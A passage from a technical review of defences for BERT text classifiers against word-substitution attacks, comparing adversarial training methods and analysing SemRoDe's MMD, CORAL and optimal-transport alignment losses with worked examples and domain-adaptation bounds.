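A ball of radius ε treats all directions alike, although few of them lead to a synonym. ASCC and DNE instead confine each word to the convex hull of its synonyms' vectors. If v₁, …, v_m are the vectors of a word and its substitutes, the hull contains every mixture

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m, with all a_j ≥ 0 and a₁ + … + a_m = 1

Setting one a_j to 1 gives a real word, so the region includes every swap on the list. Most other points, such as a mixture of 60% "juicy" and 40% "succulent", correspond to no word, but they make it possible to search using gradients. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging mixture for each word, and the model trains on the result. When classifying, DNE also combines predictions over many perturbed copies of the text.

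This approach solves the distance problem but depends on the defender's synonym list. If the attacker uses a word not on the list, that word's vector may lie outside the hull.

### The TextDefender benchmark

By 2021, researchers had proposed many defences but had tested them against attacks with different settings. Li and colleagues compared ten of these defences, along with their own FreeLB++, under the same limits. Their code and benchmark are called TextDefender.

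They chose the limits by attacking BERT with different settings. They let the attacker change 30% of the words on AG News but only 10% on IMDB, because IMDB reviews are much longer. For texts of average length, that is about 13 of 44 words on AG News and 21 of 208 on IMDB. The other limits largely match those in SemRoDe: 50 candidates per word, a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and a maximum number of queries equal to the candidates per word times the number of words, or 2,200 for an average AG News item. A greedy attack tries each candidate for each word at most once, so the query cap hardly affects it. The cap seriously restricts genetic algorithms, which performed poorly under it in preliminary tests.

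The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on clean text and under TextFooler (TF), TextBugger (TB) and BERT-Attack (BA). The attacks used 1,000 test texts per dataset, so sampling error alone could shift a score near 50% by about three points either way.

| Defence | AG News clean | TF | TB | BA | IMDB clean | TF | TB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
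| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
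| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

MixADA adds blends of training examples to the augmented data. TA-VAT works in embedding space and limits each token's perturbation separately. RanMASK hides random words and, like SAFER, combines predictions over many altered copies of the text. Li and colleagues averaged the copies' scores for both methods instead of counting votes, because votes give the attacker less information and can make a defence look stronger than it is.

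FreeLB++ matches or exceeds every other method's clean accuracy on AG News and has the best score in five of the six attack columns. In the sixth, BERT-Attack on AG News, it reaches 41.8%, while the original FreeLB scores higher and RanMASK much higher. The larger perturbations therefore help against some attacks more than others.

Data augmentation does well on AG News but poorly on IMDB. IMDB reviews have far more possible rewordings, so a sample of attacked texts covers a smaller share of them. Li and colleagues point out that augmentation also has the advantage that the attack is known in advance.

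The poor results for DNE and ASCC come partly from a rule that defenders may not use the attacker's synonym list. When Li and colleagues relaxed this rule, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. SAFER, which also uses a synonym list, improved from 31.8% to 46.6%. Earlier papers had often given attackers and defenders the same list, which means that much of the robustness they reported depended on knowing which words the attacker would try.

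The two lists in the main experiment still had a lot in common. The attackers' synonyms came from counter-fitted vectors and the defenders' from plain GloVe. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. (This conflicts with their other description, in which TextFooler's candidates come from GloVe.)

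### Changing the weights of training examples

DSRM, short for distribution shift risk minimization, uses no attacked texts and no shifted word vectors. Gao and colleagues change the importance of the training examples instead. Their starting point is the problem

min over θ of [ max over P with W(P₀, P) ≤ ε of E_P L(f_θ(x), y) ]

where P₀ is the distribution of clean data and W is the Wasserstein distance. If an attack moves every input by at most ε, moving the whole distribution also costs at most ε on average. The attacked distribution is then one of the permitted choices of P, so the maximum is at least as high as the loss under attack. A model that keeps this maximum low would be robust.

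The practical algorithm loses this guarantee because it considers only distributions that reweight the existing training examples, none of which are attacked texts. A model with zero loss on every training example therefore has zero loss under any weighting, even if an attack can fool it on every text. Gao and colleagues also treat all pairs of examples as equally far apart, so the distance no longer reflects how far a word swap moves a text.

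For each batch, the algorithm first gives all examples equal weight and takes a trial training step on a copy of the model. It measures the copy's loss on separate validation texts and computes how that loss depends on each example's weight w_i. It then sets

w_i ← w_i + η · ∂L_val / ∂w_i

where η controls the size of the change, and trains the real model with the new weights. For a plain gradient step with learning rate τ, the derivative works out as

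∂L_val / ∂w_i = −τ · ∇L_val · ∇L_i

This is positive when the gradient from example i points against the gradient from the validation texts. DSRM therefore gives more weight to examples that would make the model worse on other texts. These examples may be unusual or difficult, but they could also be mislabelled.

Formento and colleagues describe DSRM differently, as introducing perturbations whenever the loss falls below a threshold, and they group it with the embedding-space methods. That description better fits Flooding-X, another defence that Gao and colleagues compare against, so it is not entirely clear which method the DSRM baseline in SemRoDe used.

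Gao and colleagues report that DSRM raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 32.8% on SST-2, from 10.3% to 56.3% on IMDB and from 28.6% to 62.9% on AG News. On SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.5%. An epoch on AG News took 2,744 seconds with DSRM, compared with 816 for ordinary fine-tuning and 5,348 for FreeLB++.

The advantage over FreeLB++ is less certain. Gao and colleagues write that they reproduced the earlier methods, but their FreeLB++ accuracies under attack on AG News and IMDB are identical to those of Li and colleagues. The two papers' scores for undefended BERT on AG News differ considerably, and Gao and colleagues ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings. The FreeLB++ figures therefore probably come from the earlier benchmark, which set different limits on the attacks.

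On AG News, it is fairer to compare each method's gain over the undefended model in its own set-up. DSRM gains 34.3 points under TextFooler and 41.0 under BERT-Attack, compared with 32.4 and 14.6 for FreeLB++. Under TextBugger, FreeLB++ gains more, with 32.4 points compared with 24.2 for DSRM. DSRM is still relevant to the case for alignment because its results suggest that accuracy under attack can rise a lot without any adversarial examples in training. However, some of that rise could be a false gain if the training mainly changed the confidence scores that guide the attacks.

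### Why real word swaps may still get through

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can shift word vectors is strictly stronger than one who must use real words, because the first can also reach points that correspond to no text. This is true only if the permitted region also includes the real word swaps. According to Formento and colleagues, it often does not, because replacing a word usually moves its vector by more than ε.

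The problem grows with the number of altered words, because the usual limit applies to the whole table of vectors. If an attack replaces k words and moves each vector by a distance d, the total size of the change is

‖δ‖_F = d · √k

The ball must be about 2.4 times as wide to include an attack on six words as to include an attack on one. FreeLB++ can reach further because it takes more steps, but each step follows the gradient in the direction that raises the loss fastest, whether or not that leads towards a synonym.

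Formento and colleagues illustrate this with a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods. After about 30 FreeLB++ steps, they replaced each shifted vector with the nearest actual token. "Already" had become "strong", "out on" had become "partners love", and "could be" had become "xiao ko". A model trained on such points has to predict the original topic from partly nonsensical input. This may explain why both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack eventually decline as Li and colleagues add steps.

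The example may exaggerate the problem. Formento and colleagues give a step size of 5, while Gao and colleagues used steps of length 0.05 in a similar experiment. Thirty steps of that length add up to at most 1.5. Real word swaps are not always better. In the same news item, TextFooler replaced "majors", meaning the main golf tournaments, with "commandant", and Formento and colleagues mark this as a good change.

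The best perturbation size may also depend on the attack. On IMDB, Gao and colleagues found that FreeLB resisted TextBugger best with 20 steps, TextFooler with 30 and BERT-Attack with 40. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose the best setting. More steps also take longer to train. SemRoDe reports that FreeLB++ took 4,648 seconds to train on MR, nearly 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

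*Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2023) uses gradients to choose real words. Its method, GenerAT, hides some words in a text and uses a masked language model to fill them in. The language model shares its word vectors with the classifier, so the classifier's gradient can push the language model's predictions towards damaging replacements. The classifier then trains on the altered texts, with extra loss terms that train it to detect replaced words and to make similar predictions on the original and altered texts.

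GenerAT averaged 80.1% on AdvGLUE's development set, while the best earlier training method in the comparison reached 45.7%. However, GenerAT builds on DeBERTa-v3-large, a much stronger model than BERT-base. Wu and colleagues reported that an earlier DeBERTa-large reached 59.1% on the AdvGLUE test set with no special defence, compared with 35.4% for BERT-base on the development set. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of GenerAT's improvement comes from using real words.

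Even with better training examples, the losses here depend on the feature vector h only through the class scores, except in methods with extra terms, such as InfoBERT and GenerAT. With two classes, a loss that uses only the class scores changes only when h moves along w₁ − w₂. An attacked text can therefore have a low loss and still lie far from the clean texts of its class, and another swap could push h from that unusual position across the boundary. Adding a distance between the clean and adversarial distributions to the loss would also penalise displacement in the other 767 dimensions, if that distance can detect it.

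## Choosing and computing the distance between the two distributions

The idea of adding such a distance to the loss comes from image classification. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) treats clean and attacked images as two domains. Domain adaptation tries to make a model trained on one kind of data, such as studio photographs, work on another, such as phone snapshots. The goal was to train on an attack that takes little compute and still resist attacks that take more. The training attack was FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in a single gradient step. PGD takes several such steps and usually does more damage.

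Their loss adds three terms to the classification loss on clean and attacked images. The first is the gap between the mean logits of the two groups, the second is the difference between the covariance matrices of the logits, and the third pulls each image towards the centre of its own class.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, a network trained on FGSM images without these terms classified 88.8% of FGSM images correctly but only 7.4% of PGD images. With the terms, accuracy was 78.2% under FGSM and 68.6% under PGD, while clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.5%. The gain under PGD was smaller on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs of ten kinds of object, where accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.1%. Song and colleagues found that the mean and covariance terms, which they did not test separately, mattered most and that the class-centre term was less reliable.

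They also measured the distance between clean and attacked images on Fashion-MNIST, and the results only partly support alignment. Ordinary adversarial training raised the distance for FGSM images from 2.17 to 5.35, but that network still classified 88.8% of them correctly. A classifier can evidently learn to label a separate cluster if it trains on it. For PGD images, which the network had not trained on, a small distance was associated with high accuracy. The aligned network had a distance of 0.019. A network trained with a provably robust method, which has no alignment term, had a distance of 0.101 and an accuracy of 66.8%. So alignment is more likely to help against new attacks than against the one used in training.

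Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, objected that means and covariances only partly describe a distribution. They replaced the mean and covariance terms with a distance based on optimal transport and trained on images attacked with PGD. They compared defences by averaging accuracy over all perturbation sizes from 0 to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of their two networks, average accuracy was 51.9% with optimal transport, 49.3% with training on clean and attacked images without alignment, and 46.2% when the mean and covariance terms were added to that training.

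That last result conflicts with the earlier paper, in which alignment raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 53.0% to 60.2% for a network trained on PGD images. The two papers used different networks and perturbation sizes, and Bouniot and colleagues left out the class-centre term. Optimal transport did not always perform best in their tests. Against an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, it averaged 27.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.2% for the mean and covariance terms. The image results therefore give some support to alignment in general but don't establish which distance is best.

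### The combined loss for text

Formento and colleagues train their text classifier with the loss

loss = L(clean texts) + λ · D(H_clean, H_attacked)

Here H_clean and H_attacked are batches of feature vectors, D is the distance between them, and λ is the weight on that distance. L is the usual classification loss.

The attacked texts enter SemRoDe's loss only through the distance D, and no term checks whether the model labels them correctly. Any gain therefore has to come from the distance, which makes the method a fairly direct test of alignment. But nothing else in the loss corrects the model if minimizing D moves a text's representation to the wrong place. Song and colleagues, by contrast, computed a classification loss on both clean and attacked images, and Bouniot and colleagues computed it only on attacked images.

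SemRoDe also aligns the whole feature vector, whereas the first image method aligned only the logits. Formento and colleagues write their objective as a min-max problem in which the attacker maximises D, but their attack never computes D.

The researchers would have preferred a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability densities of two distributions. Estimating a density in 768 dimensions from a batch of about 64 texts is impractical, so they turned to distances computed directly from the vectors.

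### Maximum mean discrepancy and CORAL

The simplest candidate is the squared gap between the two mean vectors, ‖m_clean − m_attacked‖². Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends this by mapping each vector h to a longer list of features φ(h) and comparing the means of those lists. For example, if φ includes the squares of the entries of h, a difference in spread also appears as a difference in means.

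A kernel makes it unnecessary to compute φ. It is a function k(a, b) that equals the product φ(a) · φ(b) and measures how similar two vectors are. For n clean vectors x and m attacked vectors y, the sample estimate is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j) + (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/nm) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel:

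k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / (2σ²) )

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for vectors several widths σ apart. With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With the plain product k(a, b) = a · b, MMD reduces to the squared distance between the distributions' means.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices:

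CORAL = ‖C_clean − C_attacked‖_F² / (4d²)

C is a covariance matrix and d is the number of dimensions. Computing a covariance subtracts each group's mean, so CORAL does not measure the difference between the two means.

### Optimal transport and the Sinkhorn loop

The Wasserstein distance uses the positions of all the vectors. Solving for the best plan exactly is slow. The best plan can also change abruptly when the vectors move slightly, which makes training less smooth. The Sinkhorn method therefore solves an easier problem:

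OT_T = min over plans π of [ Σ_i Σ_j π_ij C_ij + T · KL(π, even plan) ]

C_ij is the cost of moving clean vector i to attacked vector j, and π_ij is the share of the total weight that moves between them. The even plan spreads every clean vector equally over all the attacked ones. The second term penalises departures from it, and the temperature T controls how strongly. With equal weights for all vectors, the loop runs as follows:

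1. Compute all the costs C_ij, and set an adjustment u_i = 0 for each clean vector and v_j = 0 for each attacked vector.
2. Update every clean vector: u_i ← −T · log[ (1/m) Σ_j exp( (v_j − C_ij) / T ) ].
3. Update every attacked vector: v_j ← −T · log[ (1/n) Σ_i exp( (u_i − C_ij) / T ) ].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. The average of the u_i plus the average of the v_j is the estimate of OT_T.

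The adjustments determine the plan, because π_ij is proportional to exp( (u_i + v_j − C_ij) / T ). Step 2 makes the total mass leaving each clean vector equal to that vector's weight, and step 3 does the same for the mass arriving at each attacked vector. Each step slightly disturbs the condition enforced by the other, so the loop alternates between them until both conditions nearly hold.

Because of the temperature, OT_T is not zero even between a batch and itself. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this excess:

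S = OT_T(clean, attacked) − ½ OT_T(clean, clean) − ½ OT_T(attacked, attacked)

### Two cases in one dimension

Suppose that each feature vector is a single number, with clean texts at 0 and 2. In the first case, the attacked texts are at 3 and 5, so the attack has shifted both by 3. The means are 1 and 4, so their squared difference is 9. Both groups have a variance of 2, so the CORAL distance is 0. Matching 0 with 3 and 2 with 5 moves each point by 3, so the Wasserstein distance is 3.

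For MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarity within each group is (1 + 1 + 2e⁻²) / 4 = 0.568, counting each point's similarity to itself. The four distances between the groups are 3, 5, 1 and 3, and the average similarity is 0.157. Therefore

MMD² = 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.157 ≈ 0.82

In the second case, the attacked texts are at −1 and 3. The means are equal, but the variances are 2 and 8, so CORAL is (8 − 2)² / 4 = 9. Moving 0 to −1 and 2 to 3 takes a distance of 1 each. MMD² is 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.309 ≈ 0.45.

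| Distance | Attacked at 3 and 5 | Attacked at −1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mean gap | 9 | 0 |
| CORAL | 0 | 9 |
| Wasserstein | 3 | 1 |
| Gaussian MMD², width 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian MMD², width 1 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian MMD², width 10 | 0.085 | 0.0006 |

Song and colleagues had good reason to use CORAL and the mean gap together, since each can miss a change that the other detects. CORAL compares covariances, so it would stay at zero if every attack moved the feature vector in the same direction by the same amount, however large the shift. If attacks instead moved vectors outwards evenly on all sides, the mean gap would stay at zero. Two distributions can still differ when both their means and covariances match.

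The Wasserstein distance and the Gaussian MMD are positive in both cases, but they behave differently when the groups are far apart. If the attacked texts in the first case moved to 103 and 105, the Wasserstein distance would rise from 3 to 103. MMD² would rise only from 0.82 to 1.14, because the similarity between the groups is already close to zero. Training with MMD would then have almost no gradient to move these texts back toward the clean ones.

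Optimal transport doesn't necessarily match an attacked text with its own original. In the first case, moving 0 to 5 and 2 to 3 also gives an average distance of 3. None of these distances uses the labels, so minimizing any of them can move attacked positive reviews towards clean negative ones.

The second case also shows how temperature affects the Sinkhorn divergence. With T = 1, the loop converges after one pass. The plan moves 88% of each clean point's weight to the nearer attacked point and 12% to the further one, and the divergence is 0.95. With T = 0.1, the divergence is 1.00, the exact Wasserstein distance. With T = 10, it falls to 0.57 because the plan splits each clean point's weight almost evenly between the two attacked points.

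At very high temperatures, the Sinkhorn divergence becomes a form of MMD. Bouniot and colleagues use the squared distance as the cost, so the limit is exactly the squared distance between the two means. Their tests at different temperatures therefore also give some evidence on whether matching the whole distribution matters. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 29.7% with T = 1, 27.6% with T = 100 and 5.2% with T = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it was 44.3%, 44.4% and 39.9% at the same respective temperatures.

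The settings closest to true optimal transport did worst, and a setting nearer the mean gap did almost as well as the best. This weakens the argument that comparing means is too crude. But the low-temperature results may partly reflect a poor approximation, since the loop needs more passes at low temperatures and Bouniot and colleagues used 50 at every temperature.

### Kernel width

The MMD values in the table depend heavily on the width σ. At σ = 0.1, no two different points count as similar, so the result is 1.00 in both cases and moving the points slightly doesn't change it. At σ = 10, all the points count as similar, and MMD² is close to the squared mean gap divided by σ², so the difference in spread in the second case barely affects it.

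A suitable width depends on the typical distance between vectors. The standard normal vectors in the earlier batch example are typically about 39 apart, so a kernel of width 1 would give two of them a similarity of about e⁻⁷⁶⁸, which is effectively zero. A common rule is to set σ to the median distance between the vectors in the batch, which also lets the width adjust if the features grow or shrink during training. Formento and colleagues say MMD's main weakness is its sensitivity to the kernel, but they don't give a width.

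### Small batches

Each training step estimates the distance from a small batch, and the estimate is too high on average if it includes each vector's similarity to itself. For two batches of n texts from the same distribution, the expected value of MMD² is

2(1 − κ) / n

where κ is the average similarity between two different texts. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this bias, but the result can then be negative. In the first case above it would be −0.04, even though the attack has moved both texts by 3.

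The bias also affects what the model learns. With a fixed kernel width, the model can make all its feature vectors more alike, which raises κ and lowers the estimate without bringing the two distributions closer together. The classification loss works against this, because the model still has to separate the classes.

Sampling noise affects some distances more than others. In the same standard normal example, with batches of 64, the shift of 10 units raises the expected squared gap between the batch means from 24 to 124. It raises the expected Gaussian MMD², with a width of 39, from 0.012 to 0.051. The Wasserstein estimate rises by only about one unit from its high baseline. At low temperatures, the Sinkhorn correction removes little of that baseline, because every vector in a batch is matched to itself, at distance zero.

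CORAL has to estimate a 768 × 768 covariance matrix from 64 vectors. If the attack doubled the variance in every direction, the true squared difference between the clean and attacked matrices would be 768. But matrices estimated from two batches of the same distribution already have a squared difference of about 18,700 on average, so sampling noise would hide even a large change in spread.

The example favours methods based on means, because for the first three distances the two distributions differ only by a uniform shift. Estimates from real BERT features should also be less noisy. Still, the example is a reason to expect optimal transport and CORAL to need larger batches than MMD.

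### Computing time

Computing the distance adds little to training time at this batch size. MMD requires three 64 × 64 tables of similarities, and the Sinkhorn divergence requires three tables of the same size and repeated passes over each. Both take far less computation than running BERT on two batches of text. Formento and colleagues report 694 seconds of training on MR with MMD, compared with 691 when the attacked texts had an ordinary classification loss instead. Optimal transport did slow training for Bouniot and colleagues, but this was because their larger network took 400 epochs to converge with it, compared with 200 for the other methods.

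### The comparison on film reviews

Formento and colleagues trained BERT on MR with each distance in turn, using TextFooler to generate the attacked texts. The table gives the percent accuracy on clean text and under four attacks.

| Distance in the loss | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 13.8 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 5.8 |
| L2 distance | 85.4 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 2.4 |
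| CORAL | 86.0 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 37.8 | 10.2 |
| Optimal transport | 85.6 | 28.6 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 13.4 |
| MMD | 85.8 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 28.6 |

MMD has the highest accuracy under all four attacks. Its lead over optimal transport is ten points under TextFooler but only 0.4 points, or two texts out of 500, under PWWS. CORAL beats optimal transport under BERT-Attack. None of the distances lowers clean accuracy by much.

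Optimal transport still outperforms the other defences on MR, as Formento and colleagues write, but their same claim about CORAL is only partly true. CORAL reaches 27.0% under PWWS, compared with 31.4% for InfoBERT, and 10.2% under TextBugger, compared with 11.0% for DSRM.

The L2 distance made the model easier to attack than no alignment at all. Formento and colleagues don't define it. If it is the average squared distance between the clean and the attacked vectors in a batch, then it equals

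squared mean gap + spread of the clean vectors + spread of the attacked vectors

where spread means the average squared distance from the group's own mean. In the first one-dimensional case, this gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. The model could lower such a loss by squeezing all its feature vectors together, including those of different classes, and smaller changes would then carry a text across the decision boundary. Clean accuracy could stay high, as it did here, provided the classes remained separable. An L2 distance between each attacked text and its own original would have a different effect, so this explanation is only a possibility.

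### Which MMD did SemRoDe use?

It is also unclear exactly which distance produced the best results. Formento and colleagues state twice that they use MMD with an RBF kernel. The formula they print directly after the second statement is

MMD(H_A, H_B) = ‖ E[h_A] − E[h_B] ‖²

which contains no kernel and is simply the squared mean gap. It could be a slip in simplifying the general formula. But Song and colleagues also gave the name MMD to a gap between mean logits, so the paper may be following an established habit.

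With the printed formula, the distance in the second one-dimensional case is zero, so training would not reduce the difference between the two distributions. With a Gaussian kernel, the distance would be positive, but the result would depend on the kernel's width, which the paper doesn't report. Which formula the experiments used is not clear from the paper, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check the released code.

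### Why MMD may have done best

Formento and colleagues suggest that MMD did best because it aligns lower-order statistics than the other two, which may help when training in batches. They add that optimal transport is known to work less well when it matches one batch at a time instead of the whole dataset. They also found training with it unstable, and effective only for a narrow range of settings.

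The explanation is plausible, and both the noise calculations above and the poor results at low temperature on images support it. But it fits the printed formula better than the stated kernel, because a Gaussian MMD of moderate width also responds to differences in spread and shape. If the experiments did use the squared mean gap, the explanation would be natural, since a mean is the easiest of these statistics to estimate from 64 texts.

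The evidence is one training run per distance. With 500 test texts, the sampling error on the difference between MMD and optimal transport is about three points, so the choice of test texts is unlikely to account for a ten-point lead under TextFooler. But this sampling error doesn't include variation from the random seed used in training, which could be large for a method that its own users describe as unstable.

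The weight λ may also have affected the ranking. CORAL divides by 4d², which is about 2.4 million for BERT-base. If an attack doubled a variance of 1 in every direction, the true CORAL value would be only 0.0003, which would hardly influence training with λ = 1. Formento and colleagues list their settings for MMD but not for CORAL or optimal transport, so CORAL may have done poorly partly because its weight was too low. The MMD and undefended models also differ in more than the distance, since only the MMD model had its first 11 layers frozen.

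Testing the proposed explanation would take fairly little compute. If CORAL and optimal transport do worse than MMD because batches are small, both should narrow the gap as the batch grows, once each distance has its own tuned weight and several training runs. If the ranking stays the same at 512 texts per batch, the cause is probably something else.

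## Keeping classes and sentence pairs matched

SemRoDe's alignment term compares all the clean texts in a batch with all the attacked ones, without using their labels. The two distributions can therefore match even when attacked texts from one class are aligned with clean texts from another, whichever distance the term uses.

### Equal distributions with the classes swapped

Suppose again that each feature vector is a single number. Clean negative reviews are at −1 and clean positive reviews at +1, in equal numbers. Attacked negative reviews are at +1 and attacked positive reviews at −1. The clean and attacked groups each have half their texts at each point, so the mean gap, CORAL, MMD and the Wasserstein distance between them are all zero. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever h is above zero is right on every clean text and wrong on every attacked one.

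No other classifier does better overall. At each of the two points, the clean and attacked texts have opposite labels, so any prediction is right for one group and wrong for the other:

error on clean texts + error on attacked texts = 1

SemRoDe's loss does not penalise this arrangement, because the model already classifies the clean texts correctly and the distance is already zero.

The problem also exists in milder forms. If an attack moves a share a of the negative reviews to +1 and a share b of the positive reviews to −1, then

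gap between the clean and attacked means = |a − b|

error on attacked texts = (a + b) / 2

With a = b = 0.8, the gap is zero and the classifier gets 80% of the attacked texts wrong. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the gap is 0.6 but the error is only 50%. A smaller gap can therefore go with a higher error.

SemRoDe starts close to the swapped arrangement because it trains on successful attacks. With two classes, a successful attack on a positive review always moves it to the negative side of the boundary. Formento and colleagues list this among their limitations, describing the domains as "inverted". They add that MMD won't necessarily align a class's attacked texts with its clean texts, and they leave a class-aware version to future work.

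### Bounds from domain adaptation

The standard theory of domain adaptation includes a term for this problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound on a classifier's error in a new domain. With clean texts as the first domain and attacked texts as the second, their bound for any classifier c in a given family is

err_attacked(c) ≤ err_clean(c) + G + J

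G measures how far apart the two distributions are. For any two classifiers in the family, one can compare how often they disagree on clean texts with how often they disagree on attacked texts. G is the largest such difference. J is the joint error, the lowest total that any single classifier c* in the family can reach on the two domains:

J = err_clean(c*) + err_attacked(c*)

The proof takes three steps:

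1. If c is wrong on an attacked text, then either c* is also wrong or the two classifiers disagree. So err_attacked(c) is at most err_attacked(c*) plus the rate at which c and c* disagree on attacked texts.
2. By the definition of G, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on clean texts plus G.
3. They can disagree on a clean text only if one of them is wrong, so the clean rate is at most err_clean(c) + err_clean(c*). Adding everything up gives the bound.

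In the swapped example, err_clean(c) and G are both zero, but J is 1. The bound on the error on attacked texts is then 100%, which holds for any classifier. SemRoDe's loss reduces the clean error and a distance between the distributions, but it has no term for J. Ben-David and colleagues note that when J is large, training on the first domain alone can't be expected to give a good classifier for the second.

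Alignment can even create the problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which inputs lie between −1 and 0 in the first domain and between 1 and 2 in the second. The correct label is 1 for inputs between −½ and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere, so one rule classifies both domains perfectly and J is 0. An encoder that adds 1 to inputs from the first domain and subtracts 1 from those in the second aligns the domains exactly on the interval from 0 to 1. But inputs from the two domains that land on the same point now have opposite labels, so J rises to 1. After an alignment like this, a person can still label both the clean and the attacked reviews correctly by reading them, but the classifier receives only the encoder's output.

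In ordinary domain adaptation, nobody can measure J, because the second domain has no labels. In adversarial training, each attacked text inherits the label of its original. A researcher could therefore estimate J by fitting a new linear layer to the labelled feature vectors of both clean and attacked texts, then adding its error rates on held-out texts of each kind. A total near zero would mean that the classes still match, and a total near one would mean that they have been swapped.

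Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for cases where the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains:

err_clean + err_attacked ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

Here d_labels is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and d_features is the same distance between their feature distributions. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and the bound applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_features. In the swapped example the class proportions are equal, so the bound is zero although the true total is 1. Zhao and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own example.

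The lower bound matters when an attack succeeds more often on one class. Suppose that half of the clean texts are positive but 80% of the attacked ones are. If the feature distributions are identical, the bound implies that the error rates on clean and attacked text add up to at least 3.7%. A simpler argument raises this minimum to 30%, because the classifier predicts positive equally often in both groups while the true shares differ by 30 percentage points. *SemRoDe*-style training can avoid this by drawing clean and attacked batches with the same class proportions.

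Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of unequal class proportions on three collections of digit images. Their alignment method trains a second network to tell the two domains apart and trains the encoder to prevent this. Accuracy on the new domain rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original training data kept improving. This fits the theory, although the experiment doesn't show that unequal class proportions caused the whole decline. A follow-up paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when the class proportions differ.

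### Why alignment without labels could still work

SemRoDe's gains on MR show that its alignment term cannot have swapped the classes completely. In theory the loss permits such a swap, but training may not produce one.

One likely reason is that the same encoder processes both groups. An attacked review keeps at least 70% of its words, so a weight change that moves the original towards the correct side will often move the attacked version too. The MMD model's frozen layers also limit how much it can rearrange individual texts.

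The other dimensions of the feature vector may also help keep the classes matched. Attacks usually stop just past the boundary, so suppose that attacked positive reviews are at −0.1 and attacked negative ones at +0.1, with clean negative reviews still at −1 and clean positive ones at +1. The attacked positive reviews are then 0.9 from the clean negative ones and 1.1 from the clean positive ones. With this dimension alone, optimal transport would match them with the wrong class and pull them further from the correct side.

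We now add a second coordinate, equal to +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The classifier ignores it and the attack does not change it. The attacked positive reviews are still 1.1 from the clean positive ones but now about 2.2 from the clean negative ones, so optimal transport matches them correctly. A Gaussian MMD of width 1 also pulls them in the right direction. The squared mean gap, the formula Formento and colleagues print, is zero with or without the second coordinate, so it has no effect. If their experiments used that formula, this explanation doesn't account for SemRoDe's gains.

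Some measurements suggest that attacked texts stay near their originals, at least on some datasets. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, attacked a fine-tuned BERT and compared feature vectors. On AG News, an attacked text was on average 2.4 from its original, while different texts were 3.9 apart. On Yelp the figures were 3.5 and 3.7, so an attacked review was almost as far from its original as from an unrelated review. The averages for different texts combine pairs from the same class with pairs from different classes, so they are only indirect evidence about which class an attacked text is nearest to.

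### A separate distance for each class

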